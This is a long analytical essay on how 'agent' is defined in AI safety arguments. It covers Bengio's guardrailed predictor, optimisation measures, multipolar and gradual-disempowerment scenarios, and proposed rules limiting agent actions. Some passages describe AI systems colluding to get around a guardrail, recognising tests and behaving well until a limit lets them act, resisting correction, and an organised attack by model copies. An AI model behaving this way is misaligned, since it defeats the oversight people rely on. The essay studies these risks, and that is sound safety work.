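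In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the project, Bengio (2025) explains that training must not reward the predictor for expected future accuracy either. Otherwise it could favour biased forecasts that lead engineers to give the system more computing power, which would improve its later forecasts. The predictor can still learn what effects its answers would have. Training penalises it for predicting those effects wrongly, but not for the effects themselves.

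The 2026 paper also gives a mathematical version, illustrated by a counter that starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time. Publishing any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent for a move to the right makes that the actual probability. To steer the counter to +10, a predictor could forecast 75 per cent whenever the counter was below +10 and 25 per cent whenever it was above. The counter would drift right by an average of half a step per move and reach +10 after about 20 moves, and every forecast would be accurate.

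Left and right are interchangeable at the start, so a consequence-invariant predictor has to treat them as mirror images. If it forecasts 75 per cent at +5, it must forecast 25 per cent at −5, which pushes the counter away from +10. So it cannot pull the counter to +10 from every position, but it could hold the counter at zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and that consequence-invariance is difficult to test from a system's behaviour. They require the training process to be consequence-invariant, since a half-trained predictor will almost certainly make some lopsided errors.

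This requirement distinguishes the predictor from most fixed policies, which pass Kenton and colleagues' causal test when they are considered together with their training process. If forecasts affected people differently, new data might change the predictor's answers about those effects, but its training would not favour answers that brought about a particular result.

Developers could still accidentally select a predictor for the consequences of its predictions. A company might train five predictors correctly, try them all on customers and keep the one customers liked best, which could be the one that flattered them most. The requirement forbids this, but companies commonly choose products this way.

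### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if people saw the answer and if they didn't. It compares the two probabilities using log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the log-odds would rise from −6.91 to −4.60, a difference of 2.31. With a threshold of 0.7, which corresponds to roughly doubling the odds, the scaffold would withhold the answer.

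In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that it would. It also estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction.

Bengio argues that with enough data and computing power, the predictor's confident answers become trustworthy, even if it sometimes gives an uncertain answer when it could have worked out the right one. That is enough for a guardrail of this kind, because the scaffold can refuse whenever the predictor is not confident that the risk is low. The guardrail therefore doesn't depend on solving eliciting latent knowledge (the "ELK" in the title of Bengio's talk), the unsolved problem of getting a model to reveal everything it has learned.

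The scaffold may also run searches, use tools or consult an untrusted AI agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may then be an agent, as with the chess-move classifier and its extra line of code, so their claim to have built a non-agent covers only the predictor.

### How likely is training to produce a dangerous predictor?

A perfectly trained predictor would match the Bayesian posterior exactly, but real training stops short of that. The 2026 safety argument therefore tries to show that even imperfect predictors are unlikely to be dangerous. It calls a predictor Q dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm H too far above what they would be if the system never answered:

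$$\operatorname{logit}P_n(H\mid \text{use } Q \text{ with guardrail})-\operatorname{logit}P_n(H\mid \text{never answer})>A_{\text{safe}}$$

Here logit means log-odds, P_n is the ideal posterior, and A_safe is the largest increase that the designers will accept. The main result, Theorem 5.26, is

$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

- ν_t(dangerous) is the probability that a training run has a dangerous predictor at step t. Runs differ because they start from random weights and see the data in a random order.
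- R_shell measures how rare dangerous predictors are before training. One sorts all possible predictors into bands by their loss, a measure of how far they are from the ideal posterior, and finds the share of dangerous ones in each band among randomly initialised predictors. R_shell is the largest of these shares.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within any band.

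If R_shell were 10⁻¹² and C_bad were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. If C_bad were 10¹² instead, the bound would be 1, which any probability satisfies.

The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C_bad times what it was before, and so at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed that bound either. The hard part is showing that C_bad and R_shell are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can compute either directly.

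#### Are dangerous predictors rare?

They expect R_shell to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Bengio compares this to winning at Go by chance. If only one move in a hundred is good enough and a game takes about 100 moves, a random player wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. The 2026 paper describes a hypothetical mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users. For this to happen, the guardrail would have to miss 100 dangerous messages to each user. If one predictor in a hundred would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

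Bengio and colleagues present this as an illustration and don't assume independence in the theorem. Without independence, the number could be very different. If one predictor in a million has a blind spot for slow manipulation and so misses all 10,000 messages, the dangerous share is at least one in a million, whatever the calculation that assumes independence gives. Such shared errors seem likely, because a neural network uses the same weights to answer similar questions. A predictor with this blind spot meets the definition of dangerous even though it has no plan to hurt anyone.

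The design offers some protection against this. Training has to give substantial weight to questions about harm, so a broad blind spot should increase the loss, and further training should tend to remove it. A narrow one might survive. Sampling random networks is also a hard way to measure how common such flaws are in good predictors, because almost all random networks predict very badly. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors in the bands where training ends up. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

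#### Does training make them more common?

Consequence-invariance is the reason to expect a small C_bad. Training includes no signal towards harm, so it could concentrate on dangerous predictors only if they happened to share some feature that training favours. Internal planning might be such a feature, since Hubinger and colleagues' argument suggests that training could favour it for accuracy alone. But a planner would be dangerous only if it also had a goal that led it to distort answers about safety, and training penalises detected distortions.

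#### What the argument leaves out

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, calls the argument "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". It excludes three kinds of danger:

- One-off honest mistakes. The definition of "dangerous" relies on the ideal posterior, which knows only what the data support. If nothing in the data suggests that a new solvent is poisonous, a predictor can honestly call it safe and people may still die.
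- Deliberate misuse. An accurate forecast of which attack would succeed helps an attacker as much as a defender, unless the guardrail withholds it.
- Agents built on the predictor. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described how someone could make one by repeatedly asking what to do to achieve a goal and feeding back what happened.

The paper also leaves open what happens when several predictors interact. If hundreds of scaffolded copies shared a message board, as OpenAI's models did before the attack on Hugging Face, the proof wouldn't cover them.

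Even with a perfect predictor, we have to assume that small risks don't accumulate to a dangerous level, because the guardrail checks answers one at a time. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.01, and the effects added up, the log-odds would rise by 10, multiplying the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues say developers have to check for this in each deployment, perhaps by giving the system a total risk budget.

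### Can a predictor reason well without goals?

Yudkowsky worries that a system which only computes probabilities might manage its own reasoning badly, and that worry applies here too. For example, looking for a proof helps in estimating whether a mathematical conjecture is true, but an aimless search will rarely find one.

Scientist AI has a separate component that proposes explanations and chains of argument, and the predictor estimates how likely each step is to be true. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the proposing component need not be neutral as long as the predictor is. They compare this to proof systems in which a limited but trustworthy verifier can use advice from a powerful prover without trusting the prover.

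This works well for proofs, because a bad step is easy to detect. It is less reassuring for an argument about whether a new policy will cause a war. A component that tries thousands of arguments may find one that produces a wrong prediction, just as a tool that tries thousands of plans may find a harmful shortcut.

Bengio and colleagues would also let the system use tools to reduce its error on the current question, as long as training never rewards it for effects on the world. A component that chooses its next step to improve an estimate has a goal in a narrow sense. If its computing resources are fixed and its tools only look things up, it can pursue that goal only by reasoning better. Power would become useful to it if it could also obtain more hardware.

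### The dispute over how sharp the line is

In a forum discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a critic liked the direction of the 2025 paper but thought it drew "an overly sharp distinction" between agents and non-agents, since almost any system can be described as a non-agent from some perspective. Even a language model is "merely" predicting the next token. The critic also expected a powerful enough system to form hypotheses about itself. If several models of the world fitted the data, the system might be able to choose between them based on the effects their answers would have, and people might be unable to tell.

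The design partly addresses this last point, because the ideal posterior averages over theories. If one theory gives a treatment a 90 per cent chance of working and an equally plausible one gives it 10 per cent, the correct answer is 50 per cent. A predictor that relied on either theory alone would be wrong, and training would penalise it. But a real predictor only approximates the average, and people may be unable to find its errors on questions they can't answer themselves.

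A defender, who said the paper's arguments represented Bengio's views more than their own, argued that the danger depends on how developers train a system. At one extreme, a system that takes many actions per second for years and learns from a company's share price would almost certainly be a powerful agent if it became competent. Language models trained by reinforcement learning on shorter tasks are well short of that extreme. At the other extreme, developers score a system's outputs directly, regardless of their effects. Such a system might still become an agent by accident, but the defender saw no reason to think this as likely as in the first case.

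The critic agreed that there was a spectrum and that the proposals would probably push systems away from agency, but expected the safeguards to fail at superhuman levels of ability. A model that had learned to predict deceptive agents might apply this knowledge to its own situation and work out how to collude with others to get around a guardrail. These points show that a good predictor would know how to deceive people, but not that it would have a reason to. Consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent it from having such a reason.

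Another commenter suggested that an oracle becomes an agent if people act on its advice. The defender replied that powerful agents are worrying because they select their outputs to cause certain outcomes, even if people try to prevent those outcomes, so their outputs have to change with how people plan to respond. An oracle's answers follow from a criterion such as truth, which doesn't depend on what people do with the answers.

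Suppose two lorry drivers ask whether a bridge can carry 40 tonnes. One always follows advice and the other always does the opposite. An agent that wanted both lorries to cross would tell the first driver yes and the second no, while an oracle would give both the same answer. This test resembles Kenton and colleagues' causal test and gives a clear sense in which an oracle can remain a non-agent while people use it.

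The defender set aside self-fulfilling forecasts, where truth alone doesn't determine the answer. Another commenter raised a harder case, in which someone asks an oracle what code to put in a robot and then installs it. The question "Which code will finish the job fastest?" has a true answer, but that code may do a lot of damage. As with a planning oracle, the person asking supplies the goal, and an honest answer can still be harmful.

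Someone else in the discussion asked about the drawbacks of less agentic training. Agency probably helps with difficult tasks such as curing cancer, so a system trained without it might need more computing power to reach the same ability, and the extra power might make agency more likely. The commenter suspected that finding out which effect is larger might take experiments. Those experiments would have to go well beyond what existed in 2025, when Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried the proposed methods only on short theories in specialised fields.

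### The label and the training process

Suppose two companies sell forecasts about banks, each using a system that returns a probability for each question and keeps no memory between questions. One system learned from a fixed dataset, and the other learned from how its published forecasts turned out. A definition of "agent" based on what a system can output would class both as non-agents, but only the second system's training favoured forecasts that come true by starting panics.

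The argument for Scientist AI therefore depends mostly on how the system is trained, and "non-agent" is useful mainly as a short name for a system trained that way. To check how a system was trained, an evaluator would need the training records, including records of how the company chose which version to sell. Past accuracy would not be enough, since the second system's forecasts may all have come true. If a customer connects the first system to software that trades on its forecasts, the evaluator must also examine that software, because it could start a panic even if the predictor has no incentive to cause one.

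## Optimisation and catastrophe with no agent in the machine

Every definition so far is a way to decide whether a system is an agent. One could instead look at what happens to the world. If something keeps pushing the world towards a state that would be terrible for people, it may not matter much whether it has goals or makes plans. *Defining optimization*, a wiki entry by the research group Dovetail, traces the danger of powerful AI to its ability to strongly optimise its surroundings. According to the entry, researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of an optimising system. Flint and Yudkowsky have each proposed an informal one.

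### Systems that return to a target

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a large set of starting configurations, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both the thing that does the work and the thing it works on. One example is a sealed chamber containing builders, bricks and a blueprint. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the builders rebuild it the next day.

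Flint also describes a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate x:

$$x\leftarrow x-0.001\times 4x(x^2-2)$$

Starting from 1, the estimate rises gradually to 1.414. If someone overwrites it with 5 while the program is running, it falls back to 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. The basin is limited, though. If someone overwrites the estimate with −1, it settles at −1.414, and with 30, it grows without limit.

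A ball in a valley also qualifies, since it rolls to the bottom from wherever someone puts it. A barrier on the slope would stop the ball. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift it over the barrier, so the whole system can cope with more kinds of disturbance. But the system is also fragile in a new way, because a tiny change to the robot's memory could disable the robot or make it carry the ball to the highest point.

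A tree grows towards its full size even if someone cuts off its branches, and it may sprout again from the stump. No separate part of it does the optimising. Changing the shape of its leaves would mean editing the genes in all its cells at once, whereas a robot can be given a new goal with a few changes to its memory. So a system can be hard to redirect without being an agent.

### Optimisation in bits

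In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) instead asks how small a target the system has hit. If all outcomes are equally likely without any optimisation, then

$$\text{bits}=\log_2\frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the actual outcome}}$$

Picking the best of 1,024 outcomes takes 10 bits of optimisation, and picking the second best takes 9. By this measure, the planning tool applied about 12.3 bits when it selected the best of 5,000 plans to display.

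Measuring optimisation in bits requires a ranking of outcomes and a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) describes the baseline as what we would expect if we did nothing or took some default action. Suppose a ball rolls into a valley with 1,024 resting places. If the baseline ignores gravity and treats them all as equally likely, a ball at the bottom has hit a 10-bit target. If the baseline includes gravity, the ball would have reached the bottom anyway, so the figure is zero. If a barrier lets only one ball in eight through, a robot that always gets the ball to the bottom adds log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

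Like Orseau and colleagues, Yudkowsky compares this kind of description with a mechanical one. He would call something an optimiser only if describing it as one predicts its behaviour better. That excludes the ball, because "it rolls downhill" is enough to predict what it does. The tree is less clear. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange its atoms would make a full-grown tree, so it scores an enormous number of bits, but an observer who knew enough biology might not need to mention optimisation to predict its growth.

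An optimisation score in bits doesn't measure how much is at stake. Sorting a shuffled pack of cards into one of its 52 factorial possible orders takes about 226 bits. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, and setting it takes one bit.

### Bottle caps and livers

Filan (2018), in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, objects to definitions under which a system optimises for something if there is much more of it than there would be if the system were missing or did something random. A bottle cap would then count as optimising for water in the bottle, since much more water would escape without it. But the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed to keep the water in.

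Both definitions can exclude the cap. Yudkowsky's does so because the cap's shape explains what it does, as Filan acknowledges. Flint's excludes the capped bottle because the water starts inside and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. A drop moved outside also doesn't return.

Filan's other example is his liver. Without it he would earn no money, and it is complicated enough that a mechanical description is not obviously simpler than describing it as optimising his bank balance. Yet the latter description seems wrong. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, but that we cannot generally ask which part does the optimising, just as we cannot ask whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting".

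This is a reasonable answer about livers, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to release one part of a larger system. Filan wanted a definition that someone could check by reading a program's code before running it, and he wrote in a later review that, as far as he knew, nobody had produced one.

In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he has since pointed out the opposite error, that a real optimiser can fail the test of what would happen without it. If two copies of a program attack the same server, and either would finish the job if the other stopped, the break-in would still happen with one copy removed. By this test, neither copy is optimising for the break-in.

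### Wide coverage and a missing premise

The two approaches cover much of what definitions of "agent" leave out:

| Test case | Flint's definition | Optimisation in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Optimising system together with the heater and the room | 4 bits if it picks one of 16 equally likely temperature bands |
| Fixed policy | Optimising system with its surroundings, if it corrects for disturbances | High if it brings about rare outcomes |
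| Planning tool | Only with people or software that carry out its plans and deal with setbacks | High over its list of plans; over the world, only if someone acts |
| Predictor | Not by itself | High for accuracy; over the world, none until someone uses its forecasts to choose |
| Human institution using AI | Optimising system, if it keeps returning to its aims | High if it brings about rare outcomes |

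Flint gives a face-recognition network as an example of an AI that is not an optimising system. A commenter thought Flint's definition also excluded some programs that clearly do optimise. To minimise x² − 6x, for instance, a program can set 2x − 6 to zero and get x = 3 in one step. It never moves towards a target, so nobody can disturb it on the way. A planning tool might likewise compute a harmful plan in a single step. Measuring optimisation in bits avoids this problem, because the measure depends only on the result.

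Both approaches also cover many things that have nothing to do with AI. A reviewer of Flint's essay complained that a theory of "optimisation risks" would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for completely different solutions. The reviewer thought the essay's account leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. Another commenter pointed out that an accounting program and its user together form an optimising system whose target is a correct set of accounts.

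So a safety argument based on optimisation needs to say more about the target and about what the system can overcome. It might run as follows:

1. An AI system and its surroundings together form an optimising system.
2. The target is a state in which people have permanently lost control, or one that leads to this.
3. The system would still reach the target if people tried to stop it.

The last premise plays the same role as power-seeking in Carlsmith's argument. The same commenter suggested that it would hold because people will want AI that copes with more and more kinds of disturbance, and being switched off is one more kind. That is plausible for a general-purpose system but not for optimising systems in general, since the ball never gets past the barrier without the robot. Agents that know how useful power is have a reason to resist correction. If we drop "agent" from the argument, we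 need another reason to expect resistance, and that reason will depend on what steers the system.

### People who supply the planning

One response to Carlsmith's argument modifies the paperclip maximiser story so that his three conditions (advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness) are split between a machine and a person. In the usual story, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible plans to turn everything into paperclips, including people. In the modified story, the AI is extraordinarily good at production but cannot plan strategically, so a person writes step-by-step plans for it and takes over when the work needs strategic judgement. The person also hides the system from the authorities and expands it as their power grows. Humanity still permanently loses control, except perhaps for this person.

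The response compares this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged nuclear centrifuges in Iran. The worm had no goals, and people spent years planning the attack. A more general AI could give an intelligence agency similar help with hacking, propaganda and strategy at once.

One objection is that the person and the machine together meet all of Carlsmith's conditions, so the combination is an agent and the case merely confirms his argument. The reply is that this combination differs in practice from an AI agent in three ways. Police and access controls can stop people, whereas stopping an AI from developing bad goals is a technical problem. Conspirators have to communicate and move resources, which investigators can detect. And one person can direct only a limited number of systems.

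The objection seems right that the combination counts as an agent, since it runs the whole agent loop. But the original argument still doesn't cover this case, because Carlsmith's central premise concerns systems that seek power in unintended ways, and here the machine does what its user wants. A developer could completely solve the problem Carlsmith describes and still sell the resulting system to a would-be dictator.

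This route is less dangerous as well as different, because one person can direct only so much. Someone who makes one decision a minute for eight hours makes 480 decisions a day. A thousand copies of a model that each need a decision every minute, day and night, need 1.44 million a day. The conspirators could let the copies decide more for themselves, but the more they do so, the closer they come to Carlsmith's original case.

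Another objection is that this is the familiar problem of dual-use technology. The reply is that one AI system can help with many kinds of attack and that copying it costs almost nothing. That could make the problem worse than before, but it would still be the same problem.

Others doubt that human misuse could cause an existential catastrophe. The reply is that if one person ruled forever, everyone else would permanently lose their say in the future. But past dictators have depended on soldiers and officials who could desert them, and have eventually died. A permanent regime would have to outlast its founder and have AI do most of the work of controlling people, which requires much more than a machine that is good at production.

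The response also suggests that this danger might come sooner, because systems could become capable well before they can plan strategically. That has become harder to argue since copies of OpenAI's models organised the attack on Hugging Face. The scenario doesn't depend on which comes first, since people can also misuse a system that plans.

### Competition that steers

In other scenarios, nobody plans the outcome. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) starts with a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, but they all get there. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out which steps. To keep one person away from the restaurant, it may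 be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else.

His main example is the "production web". Some companies adopt software that automates management, and the rest fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, and soon they need nothing from anyone else. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can make a legal case against the companies. By the time people realise that the companies are not acting in humanity's long-term interest, people depend on them too much to shut them down. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

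Critch then changes who does what, but all the versions end in the same way. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries relax their rules to attract business and their economies boom, so the stricter countries either follow or lose influence.

A small calculation shows how competition can produce such a result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automated firms produce 10 per cent of a country's output and grow by 10 per cent a year, while firms that keep people in charge produce the other 90 per cent and grow by 2 per cent. After t years, the automated share is

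$$\frac{0.1\times1.10^t}{0.1\times1.10^t+0.9\times1.02^t}$$

The automated sector's share is 52 per cent after 30 years and 91 per cent after 60. No firm has to change its behaviour or try to gain power for this to happen. If the government closed half of the sector, its share would recover in about nine years. Equalising the growth rates would stop the shift.

This fits Critch's main claim, that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems or companies may not be enough. He also recommends reducing competitive pressure and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. But the calculation assumes the gap in growth rates lasts for decades. The gap would shrink if customers preferred firms run by people, or if automated firms ran out of easy improvements.

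Critch declines to call the process itself an agent because he thinks doing so would cause more confusion than it is worth. The process behaves like one of Flint's optimising systems, in that it recovers when someone disturbs it. An "agent-agnostic" process can still involve agents. The software in Critch's stories negotiates deals and improves itself, and the companies end up with well-defended facilities. Only a very narrow definition of "agent" would exclude all of this software. The stories mainly show that no particular agent has to be in charge and that nobody has to intend the result.

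### Getting what we measure

Paul Christiano tells two stories in *What failure looks like* (2019). The second, about systems that seek influence, is close to Carlsmith's argument. The first begins with the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. A campaign can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work. But nobody can use trial and error to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants.

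Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap. For example, a police force might use software to reduce complaints about crime. An hour of patrols prevents one complaint, while an hour spent making the complaints form harder to find prevents three. Software that selects for fewer complaints will assign every hour to hiding the form. This doesn't require planning, since a fixed policy that engineers tuned by trial and error could do the same.

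In Christiano's story, people at first notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually society becomes too complicated for this, and millions of systems that pursue simple measures work against any large-scale repair. People may be getting richer meanwhile, so they disagree about whether anything is wrong.

Many readers take this as a story about narrow AI that isn't an agent. One critic who read it that way found it implausible, because police software that kept hiding its failures from journalists, researchers and voters would have to anticipate what all of them might do. Software like that sounds like a misaligned agent. The critic also thought that most institutions are under much less pressure to optimise than in the story, and that millions of systems with different targets might largely cancel each other out.

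Christiano answered that he hadn't meant to say anything about narrowness or agency. The systems in his first story also understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to reach goals. He wrote that he was talking about agents if "agent" covers everything that steers the future.

The story is therefore weaker evidence for catastrophe without agents than people often assume. Simple policies could do widespread harm by pursuing bad measures, but a victim survey would reveal the hidden complaints, and simple software could not counter it. A system would seemingly have to be much more capable to defeat every repair that people attempt. The researcher Carl Shulman also commented that Christiano's wording makes it easy to forget about armed force. If people in such a world united to take back control, they would fail only if AI systems controlled armies strong enough to stop them.

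### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the most detailed account of how a catastrophe could happen without coordinated power-seeking. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these institutions depend on people. People can steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions also have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative, because they need people to do the work.

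In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI does most of the work, people lose their leverage as workers and then, with less to spend, much of their influence as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to look after its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live off oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their people and be less accountable to them. Automating the police and army would also remove an old safeguard, because human officers and soldiers can refuse orders.

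Culture has a similar safeguard. An ideology that destroys the people who hold it usually dies out with them. If AI systems could preserve and spread such ideologies, the ideologies would no longer depend on healthy human hosts.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions may not correct each other. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but they think this would move the problem without solving it. People would then depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on them for taxes.

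They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the calculation about automated firms, the output of human-run firms grows by 81 per cent over 30 years, while their share of total output falls from 90 to 48 per cent. People in such a society could be much richer while losing control of it. Absolute disempowerment comes later, if people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

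They write that all this can happen even if every AI system follows its instructions. Levine gives the example of a trading program that outperforms human traders, although its creators cannot say why. A bank that refuses to use it loses money to banks that do. The program doesn't need goals of its own for this to happen, and many of the systems that take over people's work could be fixed policies or tools. Systems able to run whole companies would count as agents under most definitions, but the argument doesn't require them to have their own goals either.

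Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this kind of scenario leaves out politics. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse, as if society would slide into disaster and nobody would organise to oppose it. People have interpreted past technologies in conflicting ways, formed movements for and against them, and changed how they developed.

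This criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. They also propose ways to measure and strengthen human influence. But they don't show that the companies would win. A law that evened out the growth rates in the earlier calculation would stop the shift, and whether voters could pass one depends on how early they act. Jedlička's alternative isn't particularly reassuring, though. He expects that just anticipating advanced AI could cause severe social conflict, so the result might be a violent struggle instead of a slow decline.

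### What takes the place of resistance

Several of Carlsmith's premises survive in all four cases. Capable systems still have to become possible and affordable, people still need incentives to use them, and permanent disempowerment is still an existential catastrophe. What changes is the part about systems that seek power in unintended ways:

| Route | What replaces unintended power-seeking by AI | What stands in the way of correction |
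|---|---|---|
| Human-directed catastrophe | People seek power and use AI to get it | The people in charge, who may hide or fight |
| Agent-agnostic process | Competition favours whoever relies least on people | Rivals who replace anyone that stops |
| Christiano's first story | Systems pursue measures that no longer match what people want | Misleading measures, and systems that work against repairs |
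| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop depending on people | Dependence on AI, and people's declining influence |

If the AI is not an agent, the argument no longer supports the prediction that the AI itself will resist correction. This matters because an opponent that plans can look for the weakest point in any safeguard. Competition itself involves no planning or deliberate concealment, so people can study a market in the open and try one reform after another. If a conspiracy depends on a model that someone else runs, the provider can end it by cutting off access.

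However, a system can be hard to correct without planning to resist correction. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics because the ones that survive treatment multiply, and competition between firms can defeat a safety rule in much the same way. In one version of the production web, some people ask their governments to shut it down, but the governments find that this would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them.

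Carlsmith argues that non-agents are safe because people could notice and fix a problem in time. This argument is strong for a single faulty program whose owner wants to repair it. It is weaker when the owner is misusing the program or would go bankrupt by switching it off. It is weakest for gradual disempowerment, because people in that scenario lose their ability to fix problems.

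## What rules and risk limits leave out when they define agents

A safety argument covers less than it should if its definition of "agent" leaves out a dangerous system. When a regulation has the same gap, the system's developer may have no duty to test it, and other developers have a reason to build similar ones.

### The four properties in the AI Agent Index

Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, compiled a public database of 67 agentic systems from the end of 2024. The index is not a regulation, but they hope that auditors and policymakers will use it. They note that there is no widely accepted definition of "AI agent", so they borrow four properties from Chan and colleagues (2023):

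- Underspecification: the system can accomplish a goal "without a precise specification of how to do so".
- Directness of impact: its actions "can affect the world with little to no human mediation".
- Goal-directedness: it "acts as if in the pursuit of a particular objective".
- Long-term planning: it solves problems by reasoning about them, "constructing plans, and executing them step by step".

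An agentic system has a combination of these properties "to some significant degree". This definition sets no exact threshold, so Casper and colleagues used the chatbot ChatGPT-4o as a benchmark and left out systems that were not meaningfully more agentic than it.

A fixed policy can have all four properties, since none of them requires learning after training. A typical entry in the index is a language model in a scaffold, but the index doesn't list language models by themselves. It also gives a product a single entry even if customers can choose which model runs it, and some of those models may be much more dangerous than others.

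A planning tool can accomplish an underspecified task and make plans, but it has little direct impact because people carry out the plans. There is even less reason to call a predictor an agent if it only estimates probabilities, since it needn't plan or pursue a goal.

Casper and colleagues have a good reason to care about directness. A chatbot often causes harm only when someone acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code that it wrote, whereas an agent can break into a website by itself. But only 13 of the 67 systems in their index had a public safety policy, and only 6 had public information about external safety testing. Because the index leaves out tools, readers can't use it to check whether planning tools do better.

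### The EU's definition of an AI system

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 avoids the problem by defining "AI system" instead of "agent". Under Article 3, an AI system is a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. The preamble defines autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement".

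The Act's definition covers far more than the index does. Its examples of outputs include predictions and recommendations, so predictors and planning tools qualify. Under the definition, a system "may" adapt after deployment but does not have to, so a trained policy with frozen weights also qualifies. An ordinary thermostat does not qualify, because the preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people.

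A definition this broad does little to show which systems are dangerous, so the Act bases its stricter duties on other criteria. One is what people use the system for. A program that estimates whether someone will repay a loan can face stricter rules than one that takes thousands of actions in a video game. Another, for general-purpose models, is training computation. The Act presumes a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

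### Limiting how long a system may act alone

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) argues that training computation is a poor guide to the danger from advanced agents, because much of their ability to plan comes from computation they do while running. Limiting that computation instead would be difficult because several copies can work on the same task in parallel, one run can reuse results stored by another, and a system that keeps learning can learn to do quickly what once took slow reasoning.

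Regulators cannot just forbid an agent to bring about dangerous situations, because nobody can list all the situations that might lead to a global catastrophe. But developers usually decide which actions an agent can take, and the agent can count the ones it takes. Osogami therefore proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without a human.

Developers would first exclude any action that is dangerous by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon. The remaining danger comes from combinations of harmless actions. An agent could take T actions in a row once there was enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. Developers would give the regulator a list of permitted actions, the maximum sequence length, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

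That evidence would be hard to get. With 50 permitted actions, there are 50¹⁰, or about 98 quadrillion, possible sequences of ten, so evaluators could test only a tiny sample. Osogami also warns that advanced agents might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Such an agent could behave perfectly under each limit until one allowed enough actions to achieve its goal.

The limit would still help before then, because an agent that must stop after every ten actions can't do much between checks, whatever its goals. Osogami accepts that his proposal would slow the spread of autonomous systems and writes that this "is our intention."

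He uses a textbook definition of an agent as anything that senses its environment and acts on it. This includes systems with fixed policies as well as those that keep learning. A thermostat that switches the heating 20 times a day would take 7,300 actions a year without human approval, but its manufacturer could easily show that this is safe.

The limit mostly doesn't constrain planning tools. Osogami suggests ignoring steps with negligible outside effects, such as generating individual tokens, when counting actions. A tool could therefore reason for a week and deliver a plan that counts as one action, and a predictor's answer would also count as one.

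### Could a human click defeat the limit?

Suppose the limit is 100 actions and a task takes 10,000. The developer adds a "continue" button that an employee has to click after every 100 actions. At two seconds a click, this adds a little over three minutes to the task. Every sequence stays within the limit, but the agent does what it would have done without the limit.

Osogami intends more demanding oversight, writing that an agent that reaches its limit may consult a human and continue under "careful supervision". But in the document he would have developers submit, they only have to state when "human intervention" is required, so a regulator would need to define what counts as intervention. It could ask what the reviewers see, how long they spend on each decision and how often they catch a harmful action that an evaluator has planted.

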